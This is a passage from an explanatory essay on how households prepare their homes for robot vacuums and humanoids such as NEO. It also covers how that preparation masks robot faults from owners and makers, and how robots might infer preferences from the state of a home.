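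These people still needed help, though perhaps less often. Many of the older participants already received help with cleaning every other week, and a brother who fixes the cables properly may have to do it only once. Rescues are harder to plan for, because a robot stuck under the bed stays there until someone who can reach it visits. Most of the five older people in Soma and colleagues' study preferred to watch the robot while it ran, partly to stop it from getting stuck.

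Tenants usually need the landlord's permission to take out a door threshold or fix furniture to the wall, and they may not want to pay for improvements to someone else's property. Without these changes, they have to help the robot every day, for example by carrying it over the threshold. The same robot can create more work for a tenant than for a homeowner, even if their floors are equally cluttered.

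### More work for mother

Coggins (2022), in *More work for Roomba?*, argues that domestic robots, like earlier appliances meant to save labour, will change housework without reducing it much. He shows how this can happen using the account of the cast-iron stove in *More Work for Mother*, Ruth Schwartz Cowan's history of American housework.

In the early nineteenth century, most American families cooked on an open hearth. Dinner was usually a one-pot stew that needed only an occasional stir. The cast-iron stove changed the task. With an oven and several hobs, the cook could prepare several dishes at once but had to stay and watch them.

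Responsibilities also changed. Men had gathered and chopped the wood for the hearth and kept the fire going. Once families had stoves that burned charcoal or gas, men were no longer needed in the kitchen, and women took charge of the fire as well as the food. Finally, standards rose as ingredients became cheaper. Working families began to expect cakes and dinners of several dishes, which had been luxuries, so people ate better but women spent more time cooking.

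Coggins also cites the researcher Joann Vanek, who calculated that American women spent roughly as many hours on housework in 1974 as in 1924. Washing machines, for instance, made each load easier, but families began to wash their clothes more often. The machines still saved time in the sense that a woman in 1924 would have needed far longer to reach the standards of 1974 by hand.

Coggins has good evidence that robot vacuum cleaners change household tasks. Owners tidy beforehand, rescue the robot and clean the corners it misses. He cites a 2007 study as showing that Roomba owners often spent as much time cleaning their floors after buying one as before. His case that robots also change responsibilities and expectations is more conceptual, as he makes clear. His example for responsibilities is robot playmates, which might oblige parents to watch what their children learn about dealing with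 people. His main example for expectations is Jibo, a talking robot launched in 2017 whose owners forgave its poor performance because they enjoyed its company.

The Danish study gives better evidence that standards rise with a cleaning robot. Nearly all the households with an indoor robot vacuumed much more often than before, some daily instead of weekly. Some households whose robots could also mop went from mopping once a month to several times a week. Preparation and maintenance increased accordingly. This fits Cowan's pattern well, since the machine makes each clean easier and the household cleans more in response.

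The evidence on responsibilities fits Cowan's history less well. In her account, men withdrew from the kitchen when the stove arrived, but in Denmark the robot seems to have given many men a cleaning chore. Nobody knows whether they took it over from their partners or added it to what their partners already did.

### Would the owners swap back?

None of the 24 Danish households thought they had made a bad exchange, not even those who had to carry the robot between floors. Some were surprised by how often it needed attention, but about half of the participants no longer had to vacuum by hand at all. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people care more about the type of work than the amount. One owner hated vacuuming but found it satisfying to clean a clogged robot and see it work again.

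This is a strong reply to Coggins. Some chores are more unpleasant than others, so people who dislike vacuuming but rather enjoy maintaining a machine can be better off even if the robot saves them no time.

The households were not impartial, however. Most had bought a robot themselves and kept it, and the person in charge of the robot, who gave most of the interviews, may have enjoyed it more than the rest of the family. In Atlanta and Lausanne, where the households had not chosen to buy the robot, several decided it wasn't worth the trouble. The Danish result shows that people who keep a robot tend to find it worthwhile, but not how many others would.

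### A week's work

An example shows how much depends on the preparation. Suppose a household vacuums by hand for 25 minutes twice a week, or 50 minutes in total. Twenty-five minutes is a reasonable figure because vacuuming in Lausanne usually took between 20 and 30 minutes, although about a quarter of the sessions there lasted an hour or more.

The household then buys a robot and runs it every day. The figures for the robot are assumptions. Say that each run needs 4 minutes of preparation, that maintenance takes 10 minutes a week, and that the robot gets stuck once and needs a 5-minute rescue. The weekly total is

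7 × 4 + 10 + 5 = 43 minutes.

The robot saves 7 minutes a week. If toys and cables make daily preparation take 5 minutes instead of 4, the weekly total rises to 7 × 5 + 10 + 5 = 50 minutes, and the robot no longer saves any time.

| What the household does in a week | Minutes of work | Times the floor is cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Two manual cleans | 50 | 2 |
| Seven robot runs, 2 minutes' preparation each | 29 | 7 |
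| Seven robot runs, 4 minutes' preparation each | 43 | 7 |
| Seven robot runs, 5 minutes' preparation each | 50 | 7 |
| Two robot runs, 4 minutes' preparation each | 23 | 2 |
| Seven robot runs, 4 minutes' preparation each, and one manual clean | 68 | 8 |

If preparation takes 4 minutes, the household gets seven cleans a week instead of two, and each takes about 6 minutes of work instead of 25. Running the robot only twice a week would save the household more than half its cleaning time. By running it every day, the household trades most of that possible saving for a cleaner floor, much as Cowan's families traded theirs for better dinners.

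A robot run does not fully replace a manual clean, because the robot misses corners and may leave heavier dirt behind. The Lausanne households kept their ordinary vacuum cleaners, but used them for 8 per cent of cleaning tasks six months after the robot arrived, down from 17 per cent before. In the example, adding one weekly manual clean to the daily runs brings the total to 68 minutes, more than the household spent before it had a robot.

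The comparison may also understate the time the robot saves. People pick things up before vacuuming by hand as well. If that takes 4 minutes each time and isn't included in the 25 minutes, the old routine took 58 minutes and the robot saves 15. Many people would want the toys off the floor anyway. On the other hand, the example leaves out the time people spend watching the robot because they don't trust it alone.

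Lasting changes to the home can considerably increase the time saved. If a household spends two hours clipping up cables and raising the sofa, and this cuts preparation from 4 minutes to 2 per run, it saves 14 minutes a week with daily runs and recovers the two hours in about nine weeks. With two runs a week, it saves only 4 minutes a week and needs 30 weeks, which is longer than the six-month Atlanta and Lausanne studies.

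The household's total also doesn't show who gains. In a couple where one partner used to do all the vacuuming, that partner might now do the preparation while the other does the maintenance and the rescue. The first then saves 22 minutes a week, and the second has 15 minutes of new work. If the second partner does all three tasks, the first saves 35 minutes and the second has 28 minutes of new work. The couple saves 7 minutes in both cases.

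The timing of the work also changes. People could do the 50 minutes of manual vacuuming in two sessions, when it suited them. The 43 minutes of work with the robot are spread in small pieces over every day of the week, and the robot can need rescuing at any moment. One of the Norwegian participants had cleared the floor as well as he could and left the robot running at home. He was enjoying a train journey when the app notified him that it was stuck. He could do nothing about it from the train, but he began to wonder where it had got stuck and why.

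## Do newer robots ask less of the home?

Sung and colleagues watched Atlanta households fold rugs and put away wires for a robot that had no map. In 2010, they predicted that later robots would give people less reason to alter their homes. They expected robots to map the house, track their own paths, and sense obstacles in time to avoid them, and thought robots might use arms to rearrange things themselves. They also wanted robots to map the whole house by default, because choosing where to clean each time could be a burden, especially for children and people who knew little about technology.

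Shops now sell robots that do all of this to some extent. But nobody seems to have spent months following households with the robots of 2025 and 2026, as researchers in Atlanta and Lausanne did with earlier robots. The evidence comes from product testers, who run robots through rooms they have arranged, and from reviewers, who try one at home for a few weeks. Several of them earn a commission when readers buy a robot. Their tests show what a robot can avoid or pick up, but are only weak evidence of how much tidying a family still does.

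### Maps and no-go zones

A robot with a map can clean a whole storey in one run, so owners no longer have to shut it in a different room each day. According to the instruction site Manuals.plus, owners of the Dreame X60 Max can use its app to draw no-go zones and virtual walls, set schedules, and choose different cleaning settings for particular rooms. The robot treats a no-go zone as a solid obstacle when it plans its route.

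A virtual wall serves the same purpose as the toy cars Atlanta families used to block the robot's way, but the owner draws it only once. However, the floor inside a no-go zone stays dirty until someone vacuums it by hand. An owner who draws a zone around the cables under a desk no longer has to lift them before each run, but has to vacuum there now and then. This is probably worthwhile for a small patch of floor, though the owner is still accommodating the robot.

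Making the map takes some work too. Roborock, a Chinese maker, tells owners of its Saros 10R to follow the robot for its whole first run and watch for problems. The reviewer in Homes & Gardens' *This unexpected benefit of owning a robot vacuum* tidied everything in less than four hours before a Roomba Combo 10 Max mapped the two floors of the house. That is far longer than the 20 minutes some Lausanne households spent before their first run, but the reviewer admits to a habit of leaving things in piles.

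A robot that maps the home can still miss part of a room. In *Roborock Saros Z70 Review*, for the technology site Gizmodo, Rose describes a $2,600 robot that suddenly cleaned only the front two-thirds of a kitchen, after cleaning the same kitchen without trouble more than a dozen times in the previous two weeks.

Even cheap robots can now make maps. The Roborock Q7 M5 maps with a laser turret but cannot recognise obstacles. The testing company RTINGS found in its *Roborock Q7 M5 Robot Vacuum Review* that it handles them badly. A laser on top of the robot sits several inches above the floor, so it can miss a sock or a cable.

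### Cables, socks and pet mess

Makers put more sensors at the front of the robot, close to the floor, to detect small objects. The robot has a camera that recognises objects and other sensors that measure distance. Some distance sensors time how long pulses of light take to return, while others project an infrared pattern and work out an object's shape from how it distorts the pattern. The distance sensors also work in dim rooms, where an ordinary camera does poorly.

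The robot then has to adjust how much space it leaves around each object. Lanctot, in *Our Robot Vacuum Tests*, explains that it should keep well away from pet mess but can pass close to a shoe. If it stayed far from everything, it would miss large areas of floor.

The best robots now avoid obstacles very well. Vacuum Wars' *The Best Robot Vacuum Obstacle Avoidance in 2026* ranks robots that the reviewers bought in shops and ran through a course of 24 objects, including cords, shoes, toys and simulated pet mess. By autumn 2026, the Eufy Omni S2 had avoided all 24, and four other models had each avoided 23. Vacuum Wars did not review a robot with a dedicated system for avoiding obstacles until 2020.

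Those five are the best of many models. Techwalla's *How Robot Vacuums Are Tested* reports that CNET tested 24 models on six obstacles: a lamp cord, a pet toy, a sock and three piles of simulated pet mess. Seven models avoided none of them. One of the seven, the 3i S10 Ultra, also ran over its own dock's cord, though its maker advertises "perfect obstacle avoidance". The SwitchBot S20 avoided five of the six obstacles but got simulated mess wrapped around a wheel.

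Techwalla concludes that the robots that clean best tend to be worst at avoiding obstacles. Adrian Dunkley, an AI researcher, says this is because strong cleaning requires speed and close contact with the floor, while avoidance requires slower movement and frequent checks. The article's examples only weakly support that conclusion. The robot that picked up the most debris avoided three obstacles, while the one that did worst on thicker carpet avoided none. A better example is the Noesis Florio, whose maker warns in the app that a mode for picking up more pet hair may make the robot worse at avoiding obstacles. Owners who choose that mode may have to tidy more.

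Carpets make obstacles harder to avoid. In its *Roborock Saros Z70 Robot Vacuum Review* (2025), RTINGS found that the robot avoided 73 per cent of obstacles on bare floor and never needed help there. On carpet, it avoided 33 per cent and needed help with 17 per cent. It often got stuck on USB cords, and it sucked up the tassels of a loose rug, the problem that led an Atlanta household to cut the tassels off their rug. In its *Roborock Saros 20 Robot Vacuum Review*, RTINGS describes obstacle avoidance on carpet as the biggest frustration with that newer model too.

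Buying the newest model doesn't necessarily mean less tidying. In its *Dreame X60 Max Ultra Complete Robot Vacuum Review*, RTINGS judges the older X50 better at handling obstacles and recommends it over the newer model for cluttered homes. In the *User Manual* for the X50, Dreame tells owners to clear loose objects from the floor and remove cables from the robot's path before using it, and it repeats the sentence in the manual for the X60 Ultra.

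Manuals are a poor guide to what a robot can do, because a maker has little to lose by asking owners to do too much and may want to protect itself against claims. Roborock states in the Saros 20 manual that the user will bear any loss or damage from improper use. But Vacuum Wars, which doesn't have that liability, also advises owners to remove dangerous items and clean up pet accidents before a run, even with its top-ranked robots.

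A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a robot misses one object in 24, and a family usually leaves five such objects on the floor. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss during a run is

1 − (23/24)⁵ ≈ 19 per cent.

If the robot runs daily, the family can expect about three misses a fortnight. Many will do no harm, since a robot can nudge a shoe and carry on. But the owner can't predict which run will end with a cable in the brush, so a cautious owner clears the whole floor before each run.

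The owner is better off if the robot always misses the same kinds of objects. According to Vacuum Wars, the hardest are charging cables, drawstrings, socks, light fabric and very small toys. A family that trusts this list could pick those up and leave shoes and larger toys on the floor.

A robot that avoids objects still leaves the floor around them uncleaned. The Homes & Gardens reviewer therefore clears the floor daily, even though the Roomba can detect obstacles. Before going out, the reviewer lifts the edges of throw blankets, moves piles of laundry, and puts footstools back in place. So better obstacle avoidance reduces rescues more than it reduces preparation, at least for people who want the whole floor clean.

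### Over the threshold

At least five of the Danish households removed door thresholds for their robots. Owners of the latest models might not need to. The Saros Z70, for instance, raises its drive wheels and front wheel to cross thresholds, and Roborock rates it for heights of up to 4 centimetres. The top robot in Vacuum Wars' *The Best Robot Vacuums of 2026*, the Roborock Qrevo Edge 3 Pro, crossed a 5.7-centimetre threshold in the studio.

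Other models did less well than their advertised figures suggest:

| Robot | Advertised height | Result in Vacuum Wars' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Eufy Omni S2 | 42 mm | Inconsistent at 32 mm |
| Ecovacs T90 Pro Omni | 40 mm | Crossed 32 mm |
| MOVA V70 Ultra Complete | 90 mm, in two stages | Crossed a single threshold of about 51 mm |

The two figures for the MOVA describe different obstacles, so they don't contradict each other. For the other two, a buyer with a 40-millimetre sill would do well to try the robot while it can still be returned.

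Of the four advances, this one probably does the most to spare people lasting changes to their homes. It should help tenants in particular.

Climbing also creates new tasks for the household. In the Saros 20 manual, Roborock asks owners to make sure there are no steps or other drops near a threshold, in case the robot falls. One Lausanne household was glad that a sill kept its Roomba in the kitchen, but it would have to draw a virtual wall to confine a robot that could climb the sill.

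### An arm for the socks

Sung and colleagues suggested that robots might have mechanical arms, and in 2025 the Saros Z70 came with one. When it recognises an object it can move, a panel on its top opens and a folding arm with a pincer comes out. The robot is supposed to carry socks and balls of paper to a cardboard box, and slippers to an area the owner has marked on the map. It can then go back and clean where the object lay.

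RTINGS found that the robot detected 27 per cent of the objects it should have picked up. It succeeded in 78 per cent of its attempts to pick something up, and dropped 79 per cent of those objects in the right place. Multiplying the three rates gives about 17 per cent, so the robot would put away roughly one object in six. Most of the failures were in detection, and in one set of tests on carpet the robot detected nothing.

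Rose had even less success. In more than 40 trials, mostly with paper balls, the robot put only one ball in the box. It usually picked the paper up but dropped it on the floor nearby. Rose tried different places for the box, remapped the whole flat and received a replacement robot from Roborock, but the problem continued. BGR's *Roborock Saros Z70 Review* reports better results. The robot picked up a napkin and took a pair of flip-flops to the right place, but the reviewer still found it quicker to do the job by hand.

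All these reviews describe the robot as Roborock first sold it. The company promised software updates for June and July 2025, which may have improved the arm, but some of the limits that Roborock described to BGR are harder to fix with software. The sensors have trouble detecting black or shiny objects. The robot also may not detect a sock that is lying flat, although it can pick up one that is rolled into a ball, and rolling up a sock takes the owner about as much effort as putting it in the laundry.

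The arm creates new work for the owner, who has to set up the box away from walls and furniture and mark its position in the app. Roborock also tells owners of its robot with an arm to move items such as scissors, knives, medicines, porcelain and lit candles, partly because the robot might pick them up or drop them.

### What the dock takes over

Owners of early Roombas emptied a small bin by hand. Many newer robots empty themselves into a bag in the dock, and the dock also washes and dries their mops. Eufy's dock can store up to 68 days of dirt. This clearly removes a chore, but mopping robots need water, and their docks need cleaning too. For the Saros Z70, the work that remains looks like this:

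| Job | How often |
|---|---|
| Empty the dirty water and refill the clean | After four to six cleans, in BGR's experience |
| Remove hair from the brush | Fairly often |
| Change the dust bag | When full, or every seven weeks |
| Replace the mop pads | Every one to three months |
| Replace the side brush | Every three to six months |
| Replace the filter | Every six to twelve months |

Someone also has to clean the water tanks and wipe the sensors, wheels and charging contacts. The dock is about 38 centimetres wide and 49 centimetres high, so it is harder to hide under a hall table than the Roomba docks in Atlanta were.

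These jobs are less frequent than clearing the floor, so preparation matters more to the total. In the earlier example of a household that runs its robot every day, preparation took 28 of the 43 minutes of weekly work. If a newer robot cut preparation from 4 minutes to 1 and never got stuck, but its water tanks added 5 minutes a week, the total would fall to

7 × 1 + 10 + 5 = 22 minutes.

The household would save almost half its work and have its floors mopped as well. But if it still cleared the floor completely before each run, the total would be 28 + 10 + 5 = 43 minutes, the same as before. The robot's ability therefore saves time only if its owner trusts it enough to stop tidying.

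The Homes & Gardens reviewer of the Saros Z70 called its arm "unreliable and limited" but reported spending significantly less time on chores. The time saved probably came from the robot's other features, such as its dock and mops, which are also available on cheaper robots without an arm.

### NEO and its operators

A human-shaped robot might require even fewer changes to a home, because it could use the same doors, cupboards and handles as the people who live there. 1X, a Norwegian-American company, has been taking orders for one called NEO since October 2025. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, according to Fortune (2025), and can carry about 25 kilograms. 1X says it can unload a dishwasher, water plants and fold laundry. Notebookcheck's *1X NEO* reports that the company plans to deliver the first ones to private customers in the United States by the end of 2026.

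For now, people do much of NEO's work from a distance. Fortune reports that when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the robot in 2025, it did none of its tasks autonomously and sometimes fell over. In *Home robots can already walk* (July 2026), Vargas described new hands that can sense touch and control their force, but added that NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. The Russian technology magazine Компьютерра reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (October 2026) that an operator in a virtual-reality headset was controlling NEO.

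1X is open about its use of remote operators. According to The Robot Report, owners can book one for any chore that NEO doesn't know. The operator guides the robot through the chore, which gets it done and helps the robot learn. 1X also promises that NEO can do simpler tasks from the first day without being taught, such as opening doors for guests, fetching objects and turning off lights.

When someone operates the robot remotely, that operator shares the work of adapting with the maker and the household. The operator can use the robot to pick up a sock, which spares the household the bending but still takes a person's time. If a chore takes the operator an hour and would have taken the owner an hour, the owner saves time but the total human time spent is the same.

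Remote operators may have less to do as the robots learn. According to eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, early customers will in effect help train later robots, because their homes provide a variety of real situations. 1X claims in a press release that NEO can now generate and carry out actions across "countless scenarios". No researcher seems to have published a field study of NEO in customers' homes, and no paying customer an account of living with one, so nobody outside the company can say how often an operator has to step in.

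The household also gives up some privacy, because an operator has to see the room to guide the robot. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, an article for the Polish site CHIP, notes that this has raised doubts about users' privacy. Robot vacuum cleaners have cameras too, and the Saros Z70 lets its owner look around the home remotely, but NEO's operator is a stranger to the household.

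1X offers no-go zones that its robot will not enter, and it can blur the faces of people the robot encounters. These measures help, but blurring a face doesn't hide a letter on the kitchen table, and the robot can't tidy a bedroom it isn't allowed to enter. The owner also has to decide which rooms to close and when to let an operator in. Some people may tidy up before an appointment, as they might before a human cleaner arrives, though nobody has studied whether they do.

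What NEO needs from the home itself is even less certain. An operator presumably needs a reliable internet connection and enough light to see. Until people live with the robot, no one will know whether owners have to roll up rugs, keep stairs clear or make space in case it falls over.

Other companies are further from reaching homes or less clear about whether a person is controlling the robot. Tesla has begun making its Optimus humanoid in California, and Elon Musk has said that shipments to customers could be ready in 2027 (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). Viewers can learn little from promotional videos about how such robots would manage by themselves. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (Token Runner, 2026) looked at ten videos from six makers of humanoids. Three videos, all by Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting autonomously, and five had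 no label.

### A place built for machines

Humanoids already do better in factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. The figure is the developer's own, from a proof of concept, but it is far above the one object in six that the Saros Z70 would put away at home.

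The two machines are too different for this to be a fair comparison of robots, and the gap also reflects where they work. A car factory controls which parts arrive, where they lie and what else is on the floor, and it employs people to keep things that way. A family would have to do this work itself, and most families don't want to manage their living room that strictly.

Even a 96 per cent success rate might not be enough at home. A robot that put away 25 things every evening would get one wrong each day on average. A mistake with a sock wouldn't matter much, but someone with good wine glasses would probably keep putting them away by hand.

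## How does a prepared home hide what is wrong with the robot?

When a robot finishes its run on a cleared floor, nobody can tell from the result whether it can cope with cables, because the floor is clean either way. *Masking* is accommodation that prevents a fault from showing without removing it. If a household lifts the same cable every morning because the robot jams on it, the robot will jam again the first time somebody forgets.

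How much this matters depends on who is unaware of the fault. The person who lifts the cable usually knows why, but the company that built the robot may not know how many people do this. A robot that learned about a family by looking at its living room might also draw the wrong conclusion.

### What owners stop noticing

An owner can't find out whether a new robot avoids cables by running it on a floor that has none. A robot that can avoid cables and one that can't will both complete the run, so even a hundred successful runs don't show which kind the owner has. A single run with a cable left out would be far more informative, but an owner who has already had to cut a phone charger out of the brush has little reason to try it.

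Preparation can therefore hide an improvement as well as a fault. If a software update let a robot steer around cables, a household that always lifts them could keep doing so for years.

Owners know about the robot's fault at first. Sung and colleagues report that, before the Roomba arrived, people in Atlanta expected it to come ready to handle different floors and small objects such as toys. They soon learned otherwise, and by the sixth month they were putting away the wires out of habit. Permanent changes to the home need even less attention, so a family that took out its door thresholds years ago has nothing left to remind it that the robot can't climb.

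Owners can also ask less of the robot. The Danish owner whose robot could get into the bathroom but not out told Schneiders and colleagues, after only two weeks of owning it, that it "cleans the entire apartment, except the bathroom". The owner had "decided" that the bathroom was mostly off limits, which turns something the robot can't do into the owner's choice. With the door closed, the robot completes every run. The Atlanta family that went from three floors to a few busy rooms had made a similar but larger adjustment.

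Such a decision may be sensible, since a robot that cleans everything except the bathroom is still useful. This owner was also open about what the robot couldn't do. Lowering the goal hides a fault only once people forget that they wanted the robot to do more.

People may also notice a failure but attribute it to something else. The Atlanta households that excused early accidents as part of the robot's supposed learning were also rearranging their homes to prevent more. Where this worked, accidents would have become rarer, as people would expect if the robot had been learning. Sung and colleagues don't report whether anyone concluded that it had.

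Owners sometimes blame their own tidying rather than the robot. The Danish parent of three who ran the robot only when somebody was at home had owned one for a year and a half, and explained, "I start to doubt if I have removed clutter from the floor." Three households that were new to robots also avoided starting theirs remotely, but Schneiders and colleagues attributed this to too little trust in the robot. Four households are too few to show a trend, though it would make sense if new owners doubted the robot and experienced ones, who know what it can't do, doubted themselves.

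The researchers assign blame in much the same way. Under a photograph of a towel that a robot lawnmower destroyed, they write that the participant "neglected to prepare the lawn". They could just as well have written that the mower failed to detect a towel that anyone pushing an ordinary mower would have seen.

Classifications of robot failure also leave open whether the fault lies with the design or the user. *A Taxonomy of Domestic Robot Failure Outcomes* (Cameron, Castle-Green and colleagues, 2024) describes a classification by Tolmeijer and colleagues that separates design failures from user failures. A robot that stops on a sock could count as a design failure, because the maker did not provide for socks, or as a user failure, because somebody left the sock there. The suggested responses to a user failure include training the user. Cameron and colleagues also cite evidence that people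 trust a robot less when told that its failure was their fault. A maker therefore has good reason not to blame its customers, but customers who blame themselves unprompted may well keep trusting the robot.

### Harry Collins on repair

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has a more general explanation of how people overrate machines. In *Artificial experts* (1990), he argues that machines get their abilities from the way people embed them in society. In his account, a machine can imitate a person if people help it or overlook its mistakes.

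Collins developed the idea in an abstract for a talk planned for a 2013 software testing conference, reprinted on the testing blog DevelopSense. He compares computers to medical prostheses. A replacement heart doesn't do exactly the same job as the original, and the rest of the body compensates. Collins writes that people likewise compensate where a computer falls short of the human it replaces, which he calls "repair". If people don't notice they are doing this, they credit the machine with an ability that is partly their own.

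Owners do something like this when they say that the robot cleans the floor, since somebody has cleared the floor for it. But the comparison is limited, because moving a coffee table onto the sofa takes effort that people remember, while someone reading a message corrects a misspelt word without effort and may not notice the mistake. Collins's account fits best where the help has become a habit or was never much trouble, as when someone wipes up the crumbs in a corner that the robot always misses.

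The publisher's description of a later book, *Artifictional Intelligence*, warns that people may lose sight of the real limitations of computers. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) raised the possibility that language models will socialise people to align with them, when it ought to be the other way round. A household adapts in a similar way, though with much less at stake, when it comes to regard a floor as clean once the robot has been everywhere it can reach.

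### What the maker never hears

When a robot jams, it can send an error message to its owner's phone, and the maker may get a record too. If somebody picks up a cable before the robot reaches it, there is no error message, call to customer service or request for a refund.

Preparing the home can mislead a maker about which faults matter most. Suppose 1,000 robots each run once a day for 30 days, for a total of 30,000 runs. If nobody prepared the floor, cables would jam the robot in 10 per cent of runs (3,000 jams), and it would fail to find its dock in 2 per cent (600 failures). If households prevent nine in ten jams by lifting the cables but can do nothing about the docking, the maker's records will contain 300 jams and 600 docking failures.

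An engineer who fixed the most frequent faults first would start with the dock, even though cables would cause five times as many failures as the dock on an unprepared floor. These figures are invented, but fault counts mislead in this way whenever owners can prevent one fault more easily than another.

Research in hospitals shows how quick fixes can keep an organisation from learning. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and interviewed 12 nurses afterwards. The researchers chose eight of the hospitals because they were known for excellent nursing, so poor nursing is unlikely to explain the findings.

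They recorded 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors, such as forgetting to give a patient any medication for a whole shift. The other 166 were what they call problems, in which something a nurse needed was missing or something that shouldn't have been there was in the way. A sock on the floor would be a problem in this sense.

In 93 per cent of the problems, nurses did only what they had to do to carry on caring for the patient, which Tucker and Edmondson call *first-order problem solving*. One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit. She took several sets for her colleagues too, which may have left the other unit short. Nobody responsible for supplying linen heard about it.

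*Second-order problem solving* means also doing something about the cause. The researchers counted any action that drew attention to the problem, and still found it in only 7 per cent of cases, about a dozen. In one example, an inexperienced nurse had moved a sleeping two-year-old to another ward and left the child in a specialised intensive-care bed. A nurse on the new ward returned the bed. She also rang the intensive-care manager, said first that she didn't want to get anyone into trouble, and explained what had happened so that it wouldn't happen again.

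Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift coping with failures that the hospital could have removed. They worked around these failures because they took pride in solving problems themselves, they had little time to look for causes, and their managers were often not around. Seven of the nine nurses asked said they felt gratified when they found a way around an obstacle. The Danish owner who enjoyed unclogging the robot, and the man in Lausanne who made his flat "Roomba-safe" one problem at a time, seem to have felt much the same.

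A maker probably learns even less from households than a hospital does from its nurses. A nurse works in the same building as the people who can fix the problem, while a robot's owner has to call customer service. The maker has also told the owner, in the manual, to clear away the cables, so there seems little point in complaining about them. Hospital managers have a financial reason to investigate, since Tucker and Edmondson put the cost of the wasted time at $256,000 a year for a hospital with 200 beds, whereas a robot's maker pays nothing when a family spends four minutes tidying.

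Makers, however, can learn about faults in ways the hospitals could not. They can test robots on untidy floors and read reviews. They know about cables, because they warn about them in manuals and train cameras to recognise them. So preparation does not stop makers from knowing that the fault exists, but they are less likely to know how often it would occur without preparation and how much work people do to prevent it.

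Whether a fix removes the cause of a problem or only treats it also depends on whose problem it is. When the Danish family took out its door thresholds, it removed the cause of its own problem, and the robot never got stuck there again. But this only treated the maker's problem, since the same model still got stuck in other people's houses and nobody had told the company why this family was satisfied.

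### Failures that researchers miss

Researchers could look for the failures that makers don't hear about, but they usually start with failures that happen. According to Cameron and colleagues, a typical study exposes people to a failure the researchers chose in advance, then measures their reactions with a questionnaire. Such a study is good for learning how much an apology restores trust, for example, but it can't show which failures people prevent at home.

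Cameron and colleagues used a more open method. In 2023, they held four workshops with nine robotics experts and 16 members of the public. The participants watched a robot arm pick up and stack plastic cups, then discussed a robot that would load and unload a dishwasher. They listed ways it might fail and debated how likely and serious each would be. Participants in workshops like these can think of failures that researchers haven't thought to stage. But nobody there had lived with the robot, so they couldn't know what they would get used to doing for it, such as rinsing the plates or always putting the mugs in the same place.

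The workshops were part of a project with the appliance maker Beko, and a Beko employee is a co-author. *FAILSAFE*, Horizon's page for the project, says that even the most advanced robots still fail often, especially when they have to work by themselves for long periods. So at least one maker is taking part in research on failures before it sells the robot.

Muravyov and Cila (2026), in *Designing with Fallibility*, question how researchers decide what counts as a failure. Their paper is theoretical and contains no new observations of homes, but one of its arguments is directly relevant to masking. They argue that engineers get a robot to work in a laboratory, and because no home is quite like the laboratory, people change their homes to resemble it more closely. They cite Forlizzi's finding that Roomba owners had to tidy first, and compare this with self-driving cars' need for particular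 kinds of road.

If this is right, a robot's success at home is weaker evidence than it seems. The engineers take it to show that the robot works outside the laboratory, but the household has recreated some of the laboratory's conditions for it.

Muravyov and Cila also describe research by Pelikan and colleagues on robots in a public place, where human operators sometimes handled breakdowns by bumping one robot into another, so that the machines still seemed to be acting by themselves. NEO's remote operators could hide faults from a household in a similar way, since the owner comes home to folded laundry whoever did the folding. But 1X presumably knows when its operators have had to step in and can learn from it, whereas it has no record of a parent picking up a sock.

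### Learning from the state of a home

Some researchers would like robots to infer people's preferences from how they keep their homes. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people can't list everything a robot should leave alone when they give it a task. But people have already arranged the home to suit themselves by the time the robot arrives, so the robot can use the state of the home as evidence of what they want.

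In the paper's main example, a woman called Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. Alice has been moving around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about vases, she might well have knocked it over by now, so the robot can infer that she probably does care and go around it.

The method is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, and it works like this:

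1. The robot describes each possible state of the room, *s*, by a list of features *f*(*s*), such as the number of broken vases. It assumes that Alice values a state at *θ* · *f*(*s*), where *θ* is a list of weights. A negative weight on broken vases means that she dislikes them.
2. For a given *θ*, it considers everything Alice could have done between some earlier time and now. It assumes that she usually chooses the better action, especially when the difference is large, but sometimes makes mistakes.
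3. It adds up the probabilities of all the possible pasts that end in the state it now sees, *s*₀. The total is *p*(*s*₀ | *θ*), the probability of finding the room like this if Alice has those preferences.
4. It adjusts *θ* to make this probability as high as possible, while also taking account of what it believed about *θ* beforehand.
5. It combines the result with the task it has been given: *θ*(final) = *θ*(Alice) + *λ* *θ*(task). The number *λ* determines how much the task counts.

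Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated grids. In one, the robot had no task, but it saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees and harvested more. A robot that merely avoided changing things would have left the apples on the trees. The method failed in a room where the vase stood far from Alice's route. She had never had a chance to break it, so the robot could learn nothing about her preferences from the intact vase and walked over it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered more possible pasts and avoided this vase as well.

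Another test, with a toy train, shows how the method can infer that someone dislikes a thing she only gave up to get something else. Alice had used one of her two batteries to keep the train running. The robot inferred that she wanted the train to run, but also that she didn't want batteries, because it could hardly distinguish the two preferences from what it saw. The mistake did no harm, since a robot trying to use up batteries will also keep the train running.

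A folded rug is like the missing battery because the owner gave up having it on the floor for the sake of something else. In this case, the mistake could do harm.

### The folded rug

Suppose a robot starts with a belief of 0.2 that its owner dislikes rugs. It assumes that people who dislike rugs fold them away with probability 0.9, and that people who like rugs do so with probability 0.1. On its first run, it finds the rugs folded. By Bayes' rule, its belief that the owner dislikes rugs should become

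(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

The robot now thinks it more likely than not that the owner dislikes rugs. But many people who like rugs fold them so that the robot can clean. If they do this with probability 0.8, the calculation should be

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22.

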